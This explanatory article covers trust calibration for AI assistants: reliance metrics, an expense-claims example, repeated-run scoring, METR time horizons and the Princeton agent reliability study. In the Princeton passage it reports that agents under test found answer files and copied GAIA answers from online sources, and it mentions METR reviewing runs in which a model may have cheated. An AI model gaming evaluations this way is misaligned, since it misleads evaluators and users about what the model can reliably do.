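# Calibrating trust in AI assistants whose abilities grow faster than they can be tested

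## What does it mean to trust an assistant the right amount?

An AI assistant is a program that answers questions, drafts text, writes code or carries out tasks in response to requests in ordinary language. Most assistants run on a large language model, a system that learned to produce text from a very large body of writing. Their output is often right but sometimes wrong, and wrong answers usually sound as fluent and confident as right ones. Users therefore have to keep deciding whether to accept what an assistant produces. The study of how well people's expectations match what a machine can do is called trust calibration. It developed before AI assistants, around autopilots, ship navigation and factory controllers, where operators had to judge when to leave the machine alone and when to take over.

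### Trust, reliance and trustworthiness

In everyday speech, "trust" can mean what people expect, what they do, or a quality of the thing they depend on. Researchers distinguish the three. Trust is a user's expectation that the assistant will do a given task correctly. Reliance is the user's act of accepting an output or letting an action go ahead. Trustworthiness is how well the assistant does the task.

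The distinction between trust as an attitude and reliance as an act comes from *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review whose definitions later studies still use. In its account, beliefs about a machine influence trust, trust influences the intention to use the machine, and that intention leads to use if circumstances allow. Often they don't allow it. An operator may trust an automatic controller but have no time to switch it on, or find that switching it on takes more effort than it saves. Workload and self-confidence also affect whether trust leads to use. *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026), a paper on health questions put to language models, cites experimental evidence that a task's complexity and uncertainty changed how much people relied on an AI system but not how much they trusted it.

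The opposite case, heavy reliance with little trust, is also easy to find. In *Do We Know What They Know We Know?*, Pal, Duddu and colleagues (2026) interviewed eight graduate students as they compared explanations of electrical engineering by people and by AI. The students avoided their teaching assistants for fear of looking stupid, although they thought well of them. They used AI a great deal because it was private and always available, despite their low opinion of it. One called it "terrible at math" and added, "If I am stuck at 2 AM, AI is my only option." Eight interviews are too few to establish how common this is, but they show that it happens and why.

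Programmers show a similar pattern in a much larger sample. Stack Overflow's *Developers remain willing but reluctant to use AI* (2025), on the programming question-and-answer site's yearly survey, reported that more developers were using AI tools but trust in them had fallen. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, 84% used the tools or planned to, up from 76% a year earlier, while 46% did not trust their accuracy. This is weaker evidence than the interviews, because a programmer can use AI to generate a lot of code and still check every line.

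An assistant's trustworthiness can also change without the user's expectation changing, as when a developer updates the model overnight and it gets better or worse at some task. The reverse can happen too. Lee and See count reputation and gossip among the things that shape trust, so a colleague's horror story can lower it even if the software hasn't changed. For this reason, some researchers require more than a match between trust and trustworthiness. *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2026), a critique of the whole approach, gives the stricter condition from the automation literature that trust is warranted when the system's trustworthiness causes it. A user who took the figure of 80% from an advertisement may happen to be right, but that belief isn't based on the assistant's performance, so it won't adjust when the assistant changes.

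### Misuse, disuse and the fit between trust and capability

The terms for misplaced reliance on automation date from 1997, when Parasuraman and Riley classified how people deal with it. Misuse is relying on automation too much, which leads operators to monitor it poorly or make biased decisions. Disuse is neglecting it, which Parasuraman and Riley often traced to false alarms. If one check in 1,000 involves a fault, and the alarm goes off wrongly in 1% of the healthy ones, operators will hear about ten false alarms for every real one and soon start ignoring the alarm. Abuse is when designers or managers automate a job without thinking about how this affects the people left supervising it.

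Lee and See give examples of people trusting automation too much and too little. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* let a faulty navigation system take the ship off course for 24 hours, until it ran aground. Some paper mill operators rejected automatic controllers and so lost much of the benefit.

Psychologists call the tendency to trust a machine too much automation bias. People with this bias favour the machine's suggestion and overlook evidence against it, even when that evidence is correct. The opposite tendency, algorithm aversion, leads people to reject advice from an algorithm that they would have taken from a person. The same user can show both on different tasks.

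Lee and See represent the right amount of trust on a graph, with the automation's capability on the horizontal axis and the user's trust on the vertical axis. Trust is calibrated on the diagonal, where it equals capability. Overtrust lies above the diagonal and may lead to misuse, while distrust lies below it and may lead to disuse. They add further measures because a user can be near the diagonal on average and still understand the machine poorly. Resolution is how finely trust distinguishes levels of capability. When resolution is poor, a large difference in capability produces only a small difference in trust. Functional specificity is whether the user trusts particular functions or the system as a whole, and temporal specificity is whether trust tracks moment-to-moment changes in capability or only long-term ones.

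Many working programmers already seem to show some functional specificity in their trust. In Stack Overflow's *Developer Survey 2026* (2026), 48% said they trusted AI output when they could easily verify it, 16% trusted it for low-risk tasks only, and 7% trusted it for many tasks, including important decisions. (The site's headline, that the share with some trust rose from 31% to 87% in a year, compares answers to differently worded options and should not be read as a trend.) Their reported use is consistent with these answers. Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026) put the share who use AI mainly to write code in familiar areas at 67%, against 20% for deploying, operating or troubleshooting live systems. A survey of attitudes can't settle whether programmers trust AI for the right tasks.

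A person's general inclination to trust machines is a poor guide to whether they will misuse them. Lee and See report a 1993 experiment by Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman in which people who scored high on a scale of complacency towards automation detected 53.4% of its failures when its reliability stayed constant, while low scorers detected 18.7%. Lee and See tentatively suggest that trusting people may be better at adjusting their trust to the situation. One surprising result is thin support for that explanation, but it should still discourage anyone from trying to fix misuse by making users warier in general. *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* adds that lowering trust may drive people to avoid a system altogether without improving their decisions. In *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (2026), a paper on explainable AI, the aim is instead for users to recognise when the system is reliable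 and when it isn't, and to rely on it accordingly.

### A worked example: sorting expense claims

Suppose a company gives its finance officer an assistant that reviews employees' expense claims. It reads each claim's form and receipts, then recommends paying the claim, refusing it or asking the employee for more information. The officer either accepts the recommendation or rejects it and reviews the claim by hand. Some months later, the assistant becomes able to pay claims itself.

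Start with the sorting. Out of 100 claims the assistant gets 80 right. The officer expects it to be right 80% of the time, so on average the officer's trust is perfectly calibrated. Now look at what the officer does. Of the 80 correct recommendations the officer accepts 76 and rejects 4. Of the 20 wrong ones the officer accepts 14 and rejects 6. Two rates describe this behaviour:

- Over-reliance rate = wrong outputs accepted ÷ all wrong outputs = 14 ÷ 20 = 70%
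- Under-reliance rate = correct outputs rejected ÷ all correct outputs = 4 ÷ 80 = 5%

So an officer with exactly the right idea of the assistant's accuracy lets through 70% of its mistakes. The missing skill is discrimination, the ability to tell the cases that will succeed from those that will fail. Other officers with the same expectation could do far better or worse:

| An officer who expects 80% accuracy and... | Correct outputs accepted (of 80) | Wrong outputs accepted (of 20) | Under-reliance | Over-reliance |
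|---|---|---|---|---|
| behaves as in the example | 76 | 14 | 5% | 70% |
| accepts everything | 80 | 20 | 0% | 100% |
| rejects 20 claims at random (on average) | 64 | 16 | 20% | 80% |
| spots every error | 80 | 0 | 0% | 0% |

The officer's estimate of the assistant is correct in every row, yet anywhere from none to all of the 20 errors can get through. Calibration does not protect a user who lacks discrimination, the ability to tell which claims are wrong. The third row shows a mistake conscientious people may make, which is to send back about 20% of the assistant's work because its error rate is 20%. If the officer can't tell which 20% is wrong, most of the rejected work is good, and one in five of the accepted claims is still wrong. The officer in the first row shows some discrimination, catching six errors in ten rejections, where ten random rejections would have caught about two.

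*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) draws the same distinction formally. It defines reliance as the probability that a person follows the AI's recommendation. It then divides the loss from imperfect decisions into two parts, one from following the AI too often or too rarely, and the other from failing to tell when to follow it. Better information about the AI's average accuracy can help with the first part, but the second requires some clue about the individual claim.

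A single acceptance rate hides all this. The officer accepted 90 of the 100 recommendations, but someone who accepted all 80 correct ones and 10 of the 20 wrong ones would have the same acceptance rate, with an over-reliance rate of 50%. Of the 22 experiments on reliance that Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, eight reported how often people agreed with the AI, which doesn't show whether they were right to agree. *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* argues that researchers tend to measure calibrated trust and appropriate reliance in largely the same way, for instance by counting how often people follow the AI, even though trust is a state of mind and reliance is behaviour.

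The two rates also have weaknesses. Suppose that in 9 of the 14 errors the officer accepted, the officer would have made the same mistake alone. The assistant then misled the officer only 5 times. Ten of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed catch this with a stricter method. They ask people for their own answer first, then look at the cases where the person and the AI disagree. Measured that way, the officer began with the right answer in 11 of the 20 cases and kept it in 6. This method is more informative about the assistant's influence, but outside a laboratory hardly anyone writes down their own answer before reading the assistant's, so a real company would mostly have to use the simpler rates.

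A deeper objection is that accepting an error can still be a good decision. *Appropriate reliance on GenAI*, a 2024 Microsoft review by Passi, Dhanorkar and Vorvoreanu, describes a thought experiment by Fok and Weld in which a person is right 60% of the time at some task and the AI is right 99.999% of the time. The person is unsure and follows the AI, which happens to be wrong. Judged by the outcome, this was over-reliance, even though following the AI was clearly a sensible strategy. The over-reliance rate therefore counts errors let through and doesn't assign blame. Whether the officer should have caught more of them also depends on how much time and effort checking takes.

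### How an assistant differs from an autopilot

The automation framework applies fairly well to assistants, though the machines it covers were simpler to learn. Casner (2019), in *What Do We Tell Drivers*, recalls that even cockpit software caused "automation surprises", doing things pilots didn't expect and leaving them asking "What's it doing now?" But a fixed autopilot has a limited set of functions, so a pilot can train on each one and learn what to expect from it.

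A general-purpose assistant comes with no such list of functions. It will attempt almost anything a user types. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) argue in *Measuring and mitigating overreliance is necessary for building human-compatible AI* that this breadth can foster an "illusion of universal competence" that hides the assistant's weak spots. Functional specificity, in Lee and See's sense, is then much harder to achieve, because the user has to discover what the functions are as well as how good the assistant is at each one.

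Its abilities are also uneven. Suppose half of the 100 expense claims are ordinary domestic ones and half involve foreign currency. If the assistant sorts 48 of the 50 domestic claims correctly and 32 of the 50 foreign ones, its average is still 80%. But 18 of the 20 errors are among the foreign claims, and an officer who knows this, rather than only the average, can accept most of the domestic claims and check the rest closely. The unevenness doesn't always follow such clear categories. Passi and colleagues point out that the same request can produce different outputs on different occasions, and that an output can be partly right, which the division into correct and wrong leaves out.

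The assistant also changes while people are still learning how reliable it is. Suppose an update raises its score to 50 out of 50 on domestic claims and lowers it to 30 out of 50 on foreign ones. The overall figure hasn't moved, so an officer who follows only the average won't notice that every remaining error is now in the foreign claims. Gaining the ability to pay claims is a bigger change. The officer has months of experience with the assistant's sorting and none with its payments, and a wrong recommendation that once waited for a signature can now send money out of the company's account. One successful payment would show that the assistant can pay a claim, but it would be little evidence of how often the right amount will reach the right person.

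## Why can an assistant do a task before anyone knows how dependably it does it?

An assistant shows that it can do a task by doing it once. To learn how often it will succeed, somebody has to run it many times on inputs like those it will get in use, and check each result. Before letting the expense assistant pay claims, the finance officer needs to know whether it is dependable, meaning that it pays correctly run after run, handles ordinary variations in the forms, and does limited harm when it goes wrong. Collecting that evidence can take months, and the developer may well release another model in the meantime.

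### At least one success, or nothing but successes

Evaluators who run the same task several times can score the results in two ways. The score called pass@k is the chance that at least one of k runs succeeds. The score called pass^k is the chance that all k of them do. If every run has the same probability p of success, and no run affects another, then:

- pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k
- pass^k = p^k

If an assistant succeeds 90% of the time, its chance of succeeding at least once in five independent runs (pass@5) is 99.999%, because all five fail with probability 0.1^5, or one in 100,000. Its chance of succeeding in all five (pass^5) is 0.9^5, or 59%. Over 20 runs, the chance that every run succeeds falls to 12%.

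Which score matters to a user depends on whether there is a way to tell which run succeeded. A programmer with a thorough set of automatic tests can have an assistant write a function five times and keep a version that passes, so pass@5 fairly describes what the programmer gets. But the finance officer can't pay a claim five times and keep only the correct payment. Product demonstrations are closer to pass@k, because whoever prepares one can repeat the task until the assistant succeeds.

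### Repeated runs are not independent

Both formulas treat each run as independent and equally likely to succeed, but some tasks are easy for a model and others are beyond it. METR, a nonprofit that measures how difficult a task AI models can complete, reports results for OpenAI's GPT-5, released in 2025, on its regularly updated page *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. On tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

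Suppose its chances on the mixed tasks are even, so it succeeds half the time overall. The table compares it with an imaginary model that has a 50% chance of success on every task.

| | 50% chance on every task | A third always, a third never, a third at 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Average success rate | 50% | 50% |
| pass@5 | 97% | 66% |
| pass^5 | 3% | 34% |
| Chance of success on a task it has solved once before | 50% | 83% |

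Retrying helps GPT-5 much less than the simple formula predicts, and its successes are much more repeatable. Once it has solved a task, a user can expect it to solve the same task again about five times in six, but it has only a 50% chance of solving a different task of similar length.

METR runs each task six times, and a model that fails one time in ten will still succeed in all six runs 53% of the time. So some of the tasks that GPT-5 solved every time probably have a failure rate too high for work such as accounting.

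Two assistants with the same average error rate can therefore be very different to work with. If the errors are always in foreign claims, the finance officer can learn to check those. But there is no pattern to learn if the assistant fails on one claim in five and the one it fails on changes each time.

### The Princeton study of agent reliability

In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) used twelve metrics, grouped into four dimensions of reliability, to measure such differences separately from average accuracy. They drew on aviation, nuclear power and other industries where failures can kill people. The paper studies agents, which are assistants that take actions through tools, such as running code or issuing refunds.

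| Dimension | Metrics | How the researchers measured them |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Same outcome; same mix of actions; same order of actions; same use of time and money | Ran each task five times and compared the runs |
| Robustness | Accuracy after tool faults; after changes to data formats and tool interfaces; after rewording of the request | Introduced each disturbance and compared accuracy with the undisturbed level |
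| Predictability | Calibration; discrimination; Brier score, which combines the two | Asked the agent how confident it was after each task and compared the answer with the result |
| Safety | Compliance with rules; severity of harm when it breaks one | Had a language model look for violations and grade them |

The researchers tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two benchmarks (fixed sets of test tasks). The version of GAIA they used has 165 general assistant tasks that require web browsing, file handling and several steps of reasoning. τ-bench simulates a customer service desk, where the agent talks to a customer, consults a database, and issues refunds or changes bookings. They used 26 of its 50 airline tasks because earlier researchers had found errors in the other 24. They set randomness to zero on models that have such a setting,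 so the remaining variation between runs came from sources such as rounding and server load.

For each task, outcome consistency depends on p, the share of the five runs that succeeded. The variance of a pass-or-fail result is p(1 − p), which is highest, at 0.25, when p is 0.5. Dividing the variance by 0.25 and subtracting the result from 1 gives the outcome consistency, 1 − 4p(1 − p), which simplifies to (2p − 1)².

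| Successes in five runs | Consistency, (2p − 1)² | Score under the preprint's formula |
|---|---|---|
| 5 or 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 or 1 | 0.36 | 0 |
| 3 or 2 | 0.04 | 0 |

The last column is the result of a mistake, which the team explains on its public results site, Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*. The preprint used the variance formula meant for estimating a whole population's variance from a small sample. With five runs, that formula gives 5/4 of the observed variance. Dividing by p(1 − p) therefore gave 1.25 for any task with mixed results, and subtracting this from 1 gave a negative score, which the team rounded up to zero. As a result, an agent that succeeded four times out of five got the same score as one that succeeded twice. Four readers independently spotted the problem, and the final paper uses the corrected formula. Consistency figures quoted from the preprint make agents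 look less consistent than they were.

An agent can get a high outcome consistency score by failing regularly. The least accurate agent on the site succeeds only 16.7% of the time, yet its score is 0.80.

Rabanser and colleagues conclude that two years of rapid gains in accuracy brought only small gains in reliability, moderate on τ-bench and barely visible on GAIA. Agents tended to choose similar kinds of action from run to run but take them in a different order, and their costs varied a lot. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models have more ways of solving a problem. Nearly all the agents coped well with broken tools and changed data formats, but rewording the request caused some of them more trouble than a tool failure did. Newer models broke fewer rules, and most violations were not severe. The most common violation in the customer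 service tasks was getting the amount of a charge or refund wrong.

Calibration, the match between an agent's stated confidence and its actual success rate, improved noticeably in recent models. Discrimination, the ability to give higher confidence to tasks it gets right than to those it gets wrong, improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models did worse. An agent's stated confidence can therefore be right on average but give little indication of which tasks it got wrong, as with the finance officer in the expense example.

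In the tracker's table, calibration scores range from 0.36 to 0.93, and more accurate agents generally have better ones. Discrimination scores measure how often a randomly chosen success received higher confidence than a randomly chosen failure, so guessing would score 0.5. These scores range only from 0.54 to 0.75, and the most accurate agent, at 80.0% accuracy, is tied for the lowest.

Across the 15 agents, accuracy ranges from 16.7% to 80.0% and overall reliability from 0.69 to 0.87. Overall reliability is the average of consistency, robustness and predictability. It excludes safety so that good results elsewhere can't hide a rare disaster. An agent with 27.6% accuracy and another with 46.7% both have a reliability of 0.76.

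The two ranges aren't directly comparable, so they don't show that reliability has moved about a third as far as accuracy. A reliability of 0.87 does not mean that an agent is dependable 87% of the time, and robustness was already above 0.8 for every agent, which squeezes the overall scores together. The corrected table is also slightly at odds with the team's statement that outcome consistency remains low, since the four most accurate agents have the four highest scores for outcome consistency, between 0.81 and 0.87. By the formula, though, even 0.87 means that between one task in seven and one in five had mixed results over five runs, which may be fine for drafting emails but isn't for payments.

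Even the accuracy figures needed correcting, because Princeton's audit of its test set-up found that agents could look up GAIA's answers. The agent had access to a file containing the answer, folder names revealed which benchmark it was taking, and in many cases agents went straight to copies of the answers online. The audit also found that the agent had been failing every task that involved an Excel spreadsheet because a software component was missing. The team fixed these problems before the final results. Without the audit, readers could have mistaken some looked-up answers for skill and the spreadsheet failures for a weakness of the model.

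### Time horizons at 50%, 80% and 99%

METR's best-known measure of ability is the 50% time horizon, which Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) defined as the time humans typically take to complete tasks that a model has a 50% chance of completing. The evaluators time skilled people on a set of tasks, or estimate the time where they have no measurement. They then run the model on the same tasks and fit a curve that predicts its chance of success from the human time. The 50% horizon is the human time at which the predicted chance is 50%, and the 80% horizon is the human time at which it is 80%. A two-hour horizon refers to how long humans take, not how long the model works. The model is typically several times faster than a person on tasks it completes.

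The length of task a model can complete falls sharply when the required success rate rises from 50% to 80%. When METR first measured GPT-5, its 50% horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes and its 80% horizon was 25 minutes (tdo, 2025, *tdko's Shortform*). In February 2026, the estimates for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 were 14 hours 30 minutes and 1 hour 3 minutes. So Opus 4.6 succeeded half the time on tasks that would take a professional nearly two working days, but four times in five only on tasks of about an hour. METR's tasks are mostly self-contained software problems that a computer can mark, and it compares the model with someone new to the project.

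One failure in five is still far too many for a finance department, which would want to see a 99% horizon. METR doesn't publish one. Measuring it would require many more tasks, and very short ones, which are harder to design and to time reliably on humans. A few faulty tasks would also distort the result, since a 99% success rate allows only one failure in 100 tasks, and a single unfair task could account for it.

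If GPT-5's curve kept the same shape at higher success rates, its horizon would be about 9 minutes at 90% and about half a minute at 99%. These rough figures shouldn't be taken as estimates, because the shape of the curve is in doubt. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI models with a more flexible curve and found that 2-minute tasks are about as hard for AI as 30-minute ones. If a user cuts a half-hour job into small pieces, each piece may therefore be less dependable than they expect.

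In METR's original data, the horizons doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) puts the doubling time at about 3.6 months, with public models reaching up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks that have checkable answers.

Their full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". This is partly because some work needs an expert to judge it. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new tests for AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than humans at scoring philosophical arguments. Because computers can't mark work like this automatically, every trial takes an expert's time, and developers find it harder to train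 models on it.

The other part is the length of the tasks. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, a revision from January 2026, had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, but the evaluators had timed people on only five of them. Timing two experts on each of 40 new 24-hour tasks would take 1,920 hours, about a year's work for one person. With so few long tasks, the estimates for the best models became very imprecise. In March, Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gave Opus 4.6 a 50% horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, advised against taking the number literally. By May, METR was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

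Measured horizons also depend on choices in the analysis. The January revision raised GPT-5's 50% horizon from 138 to 214 minutes, though the model hadn't changed. In March, METR (2026) explained that fixing a statistical mistake had lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis from November, found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% however it was calculated, while a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The rate of progress is therefore more certain than any model's horizon at a given moment, but a user would need to know the horizon to decide which tasks to hand over.

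### Three hundred clean payments

The finance officer could collect the evidence directly by checking every payment the assistant makes. Suppose it makes n payments without a failure. If its true failure rate is q, the chance of n clean payments in a row is (1 − q)^n. By the usual convention, the officer rules out any failure rate that would make this chance smaller than 5%. The highest rate not ruled out satisfies (1 − q)^n = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − q) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. When q is small, ln(1 − q) ≈ −q, so q ≈ 3/n.

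Statisticians call this the rule of three: after n clean trials, the failure rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence.

| Success rate to show | Clean trials needed | Time at five claims a day |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | about 30 | 6 days |
| 95% | about 60 | 12 days |
| 99% | about 300 | 60 days |
| 99.9% | about 3,000 | 600 days |

Sixty working days is twelve weeks, but Cotra points out that Anthropic released Opus 4.6 only two and a half months after Opus 4.5. An officer who started counting on the day Opus 4.5 came out would still have needed about another week to reach 300 payments when Opus 4.6 arrived. An update can make some or all of the earlier trials irrelevant.

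The test is also hard to pass. An assistant that succeeds exactly 99% of the time has only a 5% chance of making 300 payments without a failure. Even one that succeeds 99.9% of the time will fail at least once in about a quarter of 300-payment tests. After one failure, the officer needs about 470 payments instead of 300 to support the same claim.

The rule holds only if the officer notices every failure and the 300 claims resemble those still to come, which most offices can't promise. Three hundred domestic claims are no evidence about foreign ones. Paying the same claim 300 times in a test system would be worse still, because an assistant may always succeed on one task and always fail on a similar one, as GPT-5's results illustrate.

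Developers and evaluators can work faster than an office that handles five claims a day. METR says the roughly 1,000 runs in one of its evaluations should take about a day, but in practice the process takes at least one to two weeks because equipment breaks down, tasks need fixing, and people have to review runs in which the model may have cheated. In May 2026, METR still listed GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 among recent models without a published horizon. Even with results from a thousand runs on software problems, the officer would still have to guess how dependably the assistant handles expense claims.

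### Does dependability lag behind, or fall further behind?

METR's data suggest that assistants are becoming more dependable as they become more capable. The 50% and 80% horizons have followed very similar trends, and METR expects horizons at higher levels of reliability to do the same. If so, dependability trails capability by a fixed delay. Assuming GPT-5's ratio between the two horizons and a doubling time of 3.6 months, a task that the best models complete half the time today is one they would complete 80% of the time in about nine months. Reaching 99% would take nearly two and a half years from today, if the curve held its shape up to that level.

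This is a real objection to the more pessimistic reading of the Princeton results, because a longer 80% horizon means greater dependability on any given task. But the two bodies of work are compatible, because Rabanser and colleagues also count things that METR's horizons leave out, such as whether an agent's confidence identifies its failures and whether it can handle a reworded request. One comparison between models can't settle whether the gap is widening. In the February figures, Opus 4.6's 50% horizon was about 14 times its 80% horizon, compared with five or six times for GPT-5, but the uncertainty was as wide as 5.3 to 66 hours. Even a fixed delay is a problem for users, because people start using each new ability while its dependability is still low.

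Another objection is that separate measures of reliability will become redundant as models improve. An assistant that is right 100% of the time is also consistent, and it can be perfectly calibrated by always reporting certainty. Rabanser and colleagues agree that this holds for a perfect model but answer that current models are far from perfect. Evaluators also keep moving to harder tasks as models improve, so models keep falling short of 100%.

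The objection is stronger than that answer allows, since accuracy starts to guarantee consistency well before it reaches 100%. By the study's own formula, an agent with 60% accuracy could have an outcome consistency as low as 0.04, but the minimum rises to 0.81 at 95% accuracy and 0.96 at 99%. On a narrow, familiar task such as sorting domestic claims, a good enough accuracy figure may be nearly all the officer needs. But it doesn't show how serious a failure is. One wrong payment in 100 might be a mistyped taxi fare or the whole travel budget, so the study calls for stricter requirements for agents that act without a person's approval.

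The study's narrow coverage is a more serious limitation. It uses two benchmarks, one cut down to 26 tasks, with a single software set-up for each, and it relies on a language model to judge safety. Setting randomness to zero may also have made agents look more consistent than they are in ordinary use. The newest models tested, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, date from the first half of 2026. On GAIA, those two were no more reliable than their predecessors, though later models may have done better.

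The limited evidence on late-2026 models comes mostly from real work, and it measures success without repeated runs. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) of Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, tested six models on tasks from the group's own work. None met the group's standard for an employee, not even Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which lead Epoch's index of general capability. OpenAI's figures for its own research staff are similarly uneven. Agents completed 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours, according to Udinmwen (2026) in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks in inference, the process of running a trained model.

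*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) gives the lowest recent estimates at the 80% level. Extrapolating from general benchmark scores, Naam calculated that the best models should have had an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours by September 2026. Naam's estimates from OpenAI's and Google's internal data are roughly 12 and 9 minutes, or 133 and 177 times shorter. The comparison probably exaggerates the gap, because the 26.7 hours is a projection rather than a measurement and real workloads include impossible requests. If 15% of the tasks were impossible, an agent would have to succeed on 94% of the others to reach 80% overall. Still, a manager who hands over a day's work because of a benchmark score is relying on the projection, while the people at OpenAI and Google were getting results closer to the estimates of 12 and 9 minutes.

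## How do people guess what an assistant can do before they have tested it?

The finance officer needs about 300 payments without an error to establish a 99% success rate, but will form an opinion of the assistant after three or four. If the assistant correctly works out a hotel bill in Japanese yen, the officer may conclude that it can certainly add up taxi fares. That would be a safe conclusion about a human colleague, since nearly everyone who can do the first can do the second, but it is a guess about an assistant. Researchers have measured how people make such guesses and how often they are wrong.

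### From one answer to the next

People see how a model answers one question and infer how it will do on others, much as they judge a person's expertise. In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) call this the human generalization function. If a model can answer college physics questions, people expect it to manage elementary maths, but they may conclude nothing about Japanese literature. How far a person generalizes is the difference between b(x | f), their belief that model f will answer question x correctly, and b(x | x′, f), the same belief after seeing its answer to another question, x′.

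Researchers measured how seeing a language model answer one question changes people's expectations about another. They asked paid online participants how likely the model was to get a certain question right, then showed them how it had answered a different question and let them revise their estimate. They collected 18,972 of these judgements, using questions from 79 benchmark tasks in subjects such as law, chemistry and logic. For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people didn't change their estimate, so the researchers trained BERT, a small language model, to find pairs that would, and showed participants more of those.

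BERT could also predict how new participants would react. Given one pair that changed people's beliefs and one that didn't, it ranked them correctly 81% of the time, compared with 60% for a method that used only whether the first answer was right. So people generalize in fairly consistent ways. They also react more to failure, with BERT estimating an average 46% chance of a changed belief after a wrong answer and 32% after a right one.

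Consistent inferences can still be wrong. In a smaller survey on high-school chemistry and logic puzzles, participants judged answers without knowing whether a person or a model had written them. When they felt confident that the next answer would be right, it was right more often if it came from a person. When the answers came from a model, participants' confidence was not clearly linked to accuracy. The survey covered only these two subjects, and all the human answers came from 15 people.

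### How a better model can do worse in use

Vafa and colleagues use two imaginary models to illustrate the danger of guessing what a model can do. The first can do only arithmetic. The second can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but, oddly, not single-variable calculus. The second would do at least as well on any fixed test, but users choose which questions to ask. Suppose they have 100 of each type. If they correctly see that the first model is good only for arithmetic, they ask it only those questions and it gets all 100 right. If they watch the second model do advanced calculus and give it all 300 questions, it gets 200 right and 100 wrong, and the success rate falls to 67%. That is still 100 more right answers than the first model gave, so users are worse off only if a wrong answer does more harm than a right one does good.

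The researchers built that cost into their test of eight real models. Let y be 1 if the model answers correctly and 0 if not, let b be the person's belief that it will, and let α be the cost of a wrong answer relative to the value of a right one. The score for one question is:

yb + α(1 − y)(1 − b)

The score is higher when people are confident in the model's right answers and doubtful about its wrong ones. If a wrong answer does α times as much harm as a right answer does good, a person should use the model only when b, their estimate of the chance that it is right, is at least α/(1 + α). That threshold is 50% if α is 1 and 99% if α is 99. The researchers averaged the scores and scaled them from 0 to 1.

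| Model | Score if users need 50% confidence | Score if users need 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Alpaca (7B) | 0.466 | 0.392 |
| Llama-2 (70B) | 0.512 | 0.381 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.528 | 0.382 |
| GPT-4 | 0.569 | 0.379 |

GPT-4, the most capable of the eight, has the best score when errors matter little and the worst when they matter a great deal. Vafa and colleagues conclude that larger models can give people false confidence. The evidence for that ranking is weak, because at 99% only 0.013 separates GPT-4 from Alpaca, the researchers sampled just 500 pairs of questions, and they used BERT's estimates of people's beliefs. It is more informative that all the scores are low. At 99%, nearly all the weight is on questions the model got wrong, so a score of 0.38, which is roughly what every model got, means that people would have given those wrong answers, on average, about a 62% chance of being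 right.

All eight models are now outdated, and nobody appears to have repeated the survey with models from 2025 or 2026. The closest study is *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025), a laboratory experiment in which people predicted the choices of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. Their predictions were closer to people's choices than to the model's. The experiment was about choices rather than correct answers, but participants again seem to have based their predictions on human behaviour.

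### Hard tasks, easy tasks and uneven ability

Guesses based on what people can do go wrong because an assistant's abilities are uneven in ways that a person's are not. In *Human Learning about AI*, Dreyfuss and Raux (2024) gave 414 multiple-choice maths problems to the August 2023 version of ChatGPT and to online participants. ChatGPT got 82% right and the average person 67%. People did worse on the harder problems, but ChatGPT failed about 20% of the problems at every level of difficulty, including those that almost everyone could solve, so its success on a hard problem was no sign that it would solve an easy one.

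People tend to judge an AI by what humans find difficult, a habit Dreyfuss and Raux call human projection. They asked participants to predict how likely a random person and ChatGPT were to solve various problems. For every 10-percentage-point rise in the share of people who failed a problem, participants lowered their estimate by about 6.5 points for a random person and 3.2 points for ChatGPT. The right adjustment for ChatGPT was close to zero. Participants also lost more confidence in ChatGPT after it failed an easy problem than after it failed a hard one.

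Projection can lead people to delegate too much to an AI. In a second experiment, participants repeatedly chose between a person and an AI for two kinds of problem. People solved 78% of the easy kind and 23% of the hard kind, while the AI solved 66% of each. After 60 choices with feedback, participants decided who would do ten more problems of each kind. Using people for the easy problems and the AI for the hard ones would produce 14.4 right answers on average, against 13.2 for using the AI throughout. When the AI had a name and typed out its answers like a chatbot, 34% of participants gave it all the problems and 55% made the best choice. When the researchers presented it as a plain "black box", 15% gave it all the problems and 73% made the best choice. Relying entirely on the AI lost only 1.2 right answers in 20 on average, but some participants still did so after all that feedback.

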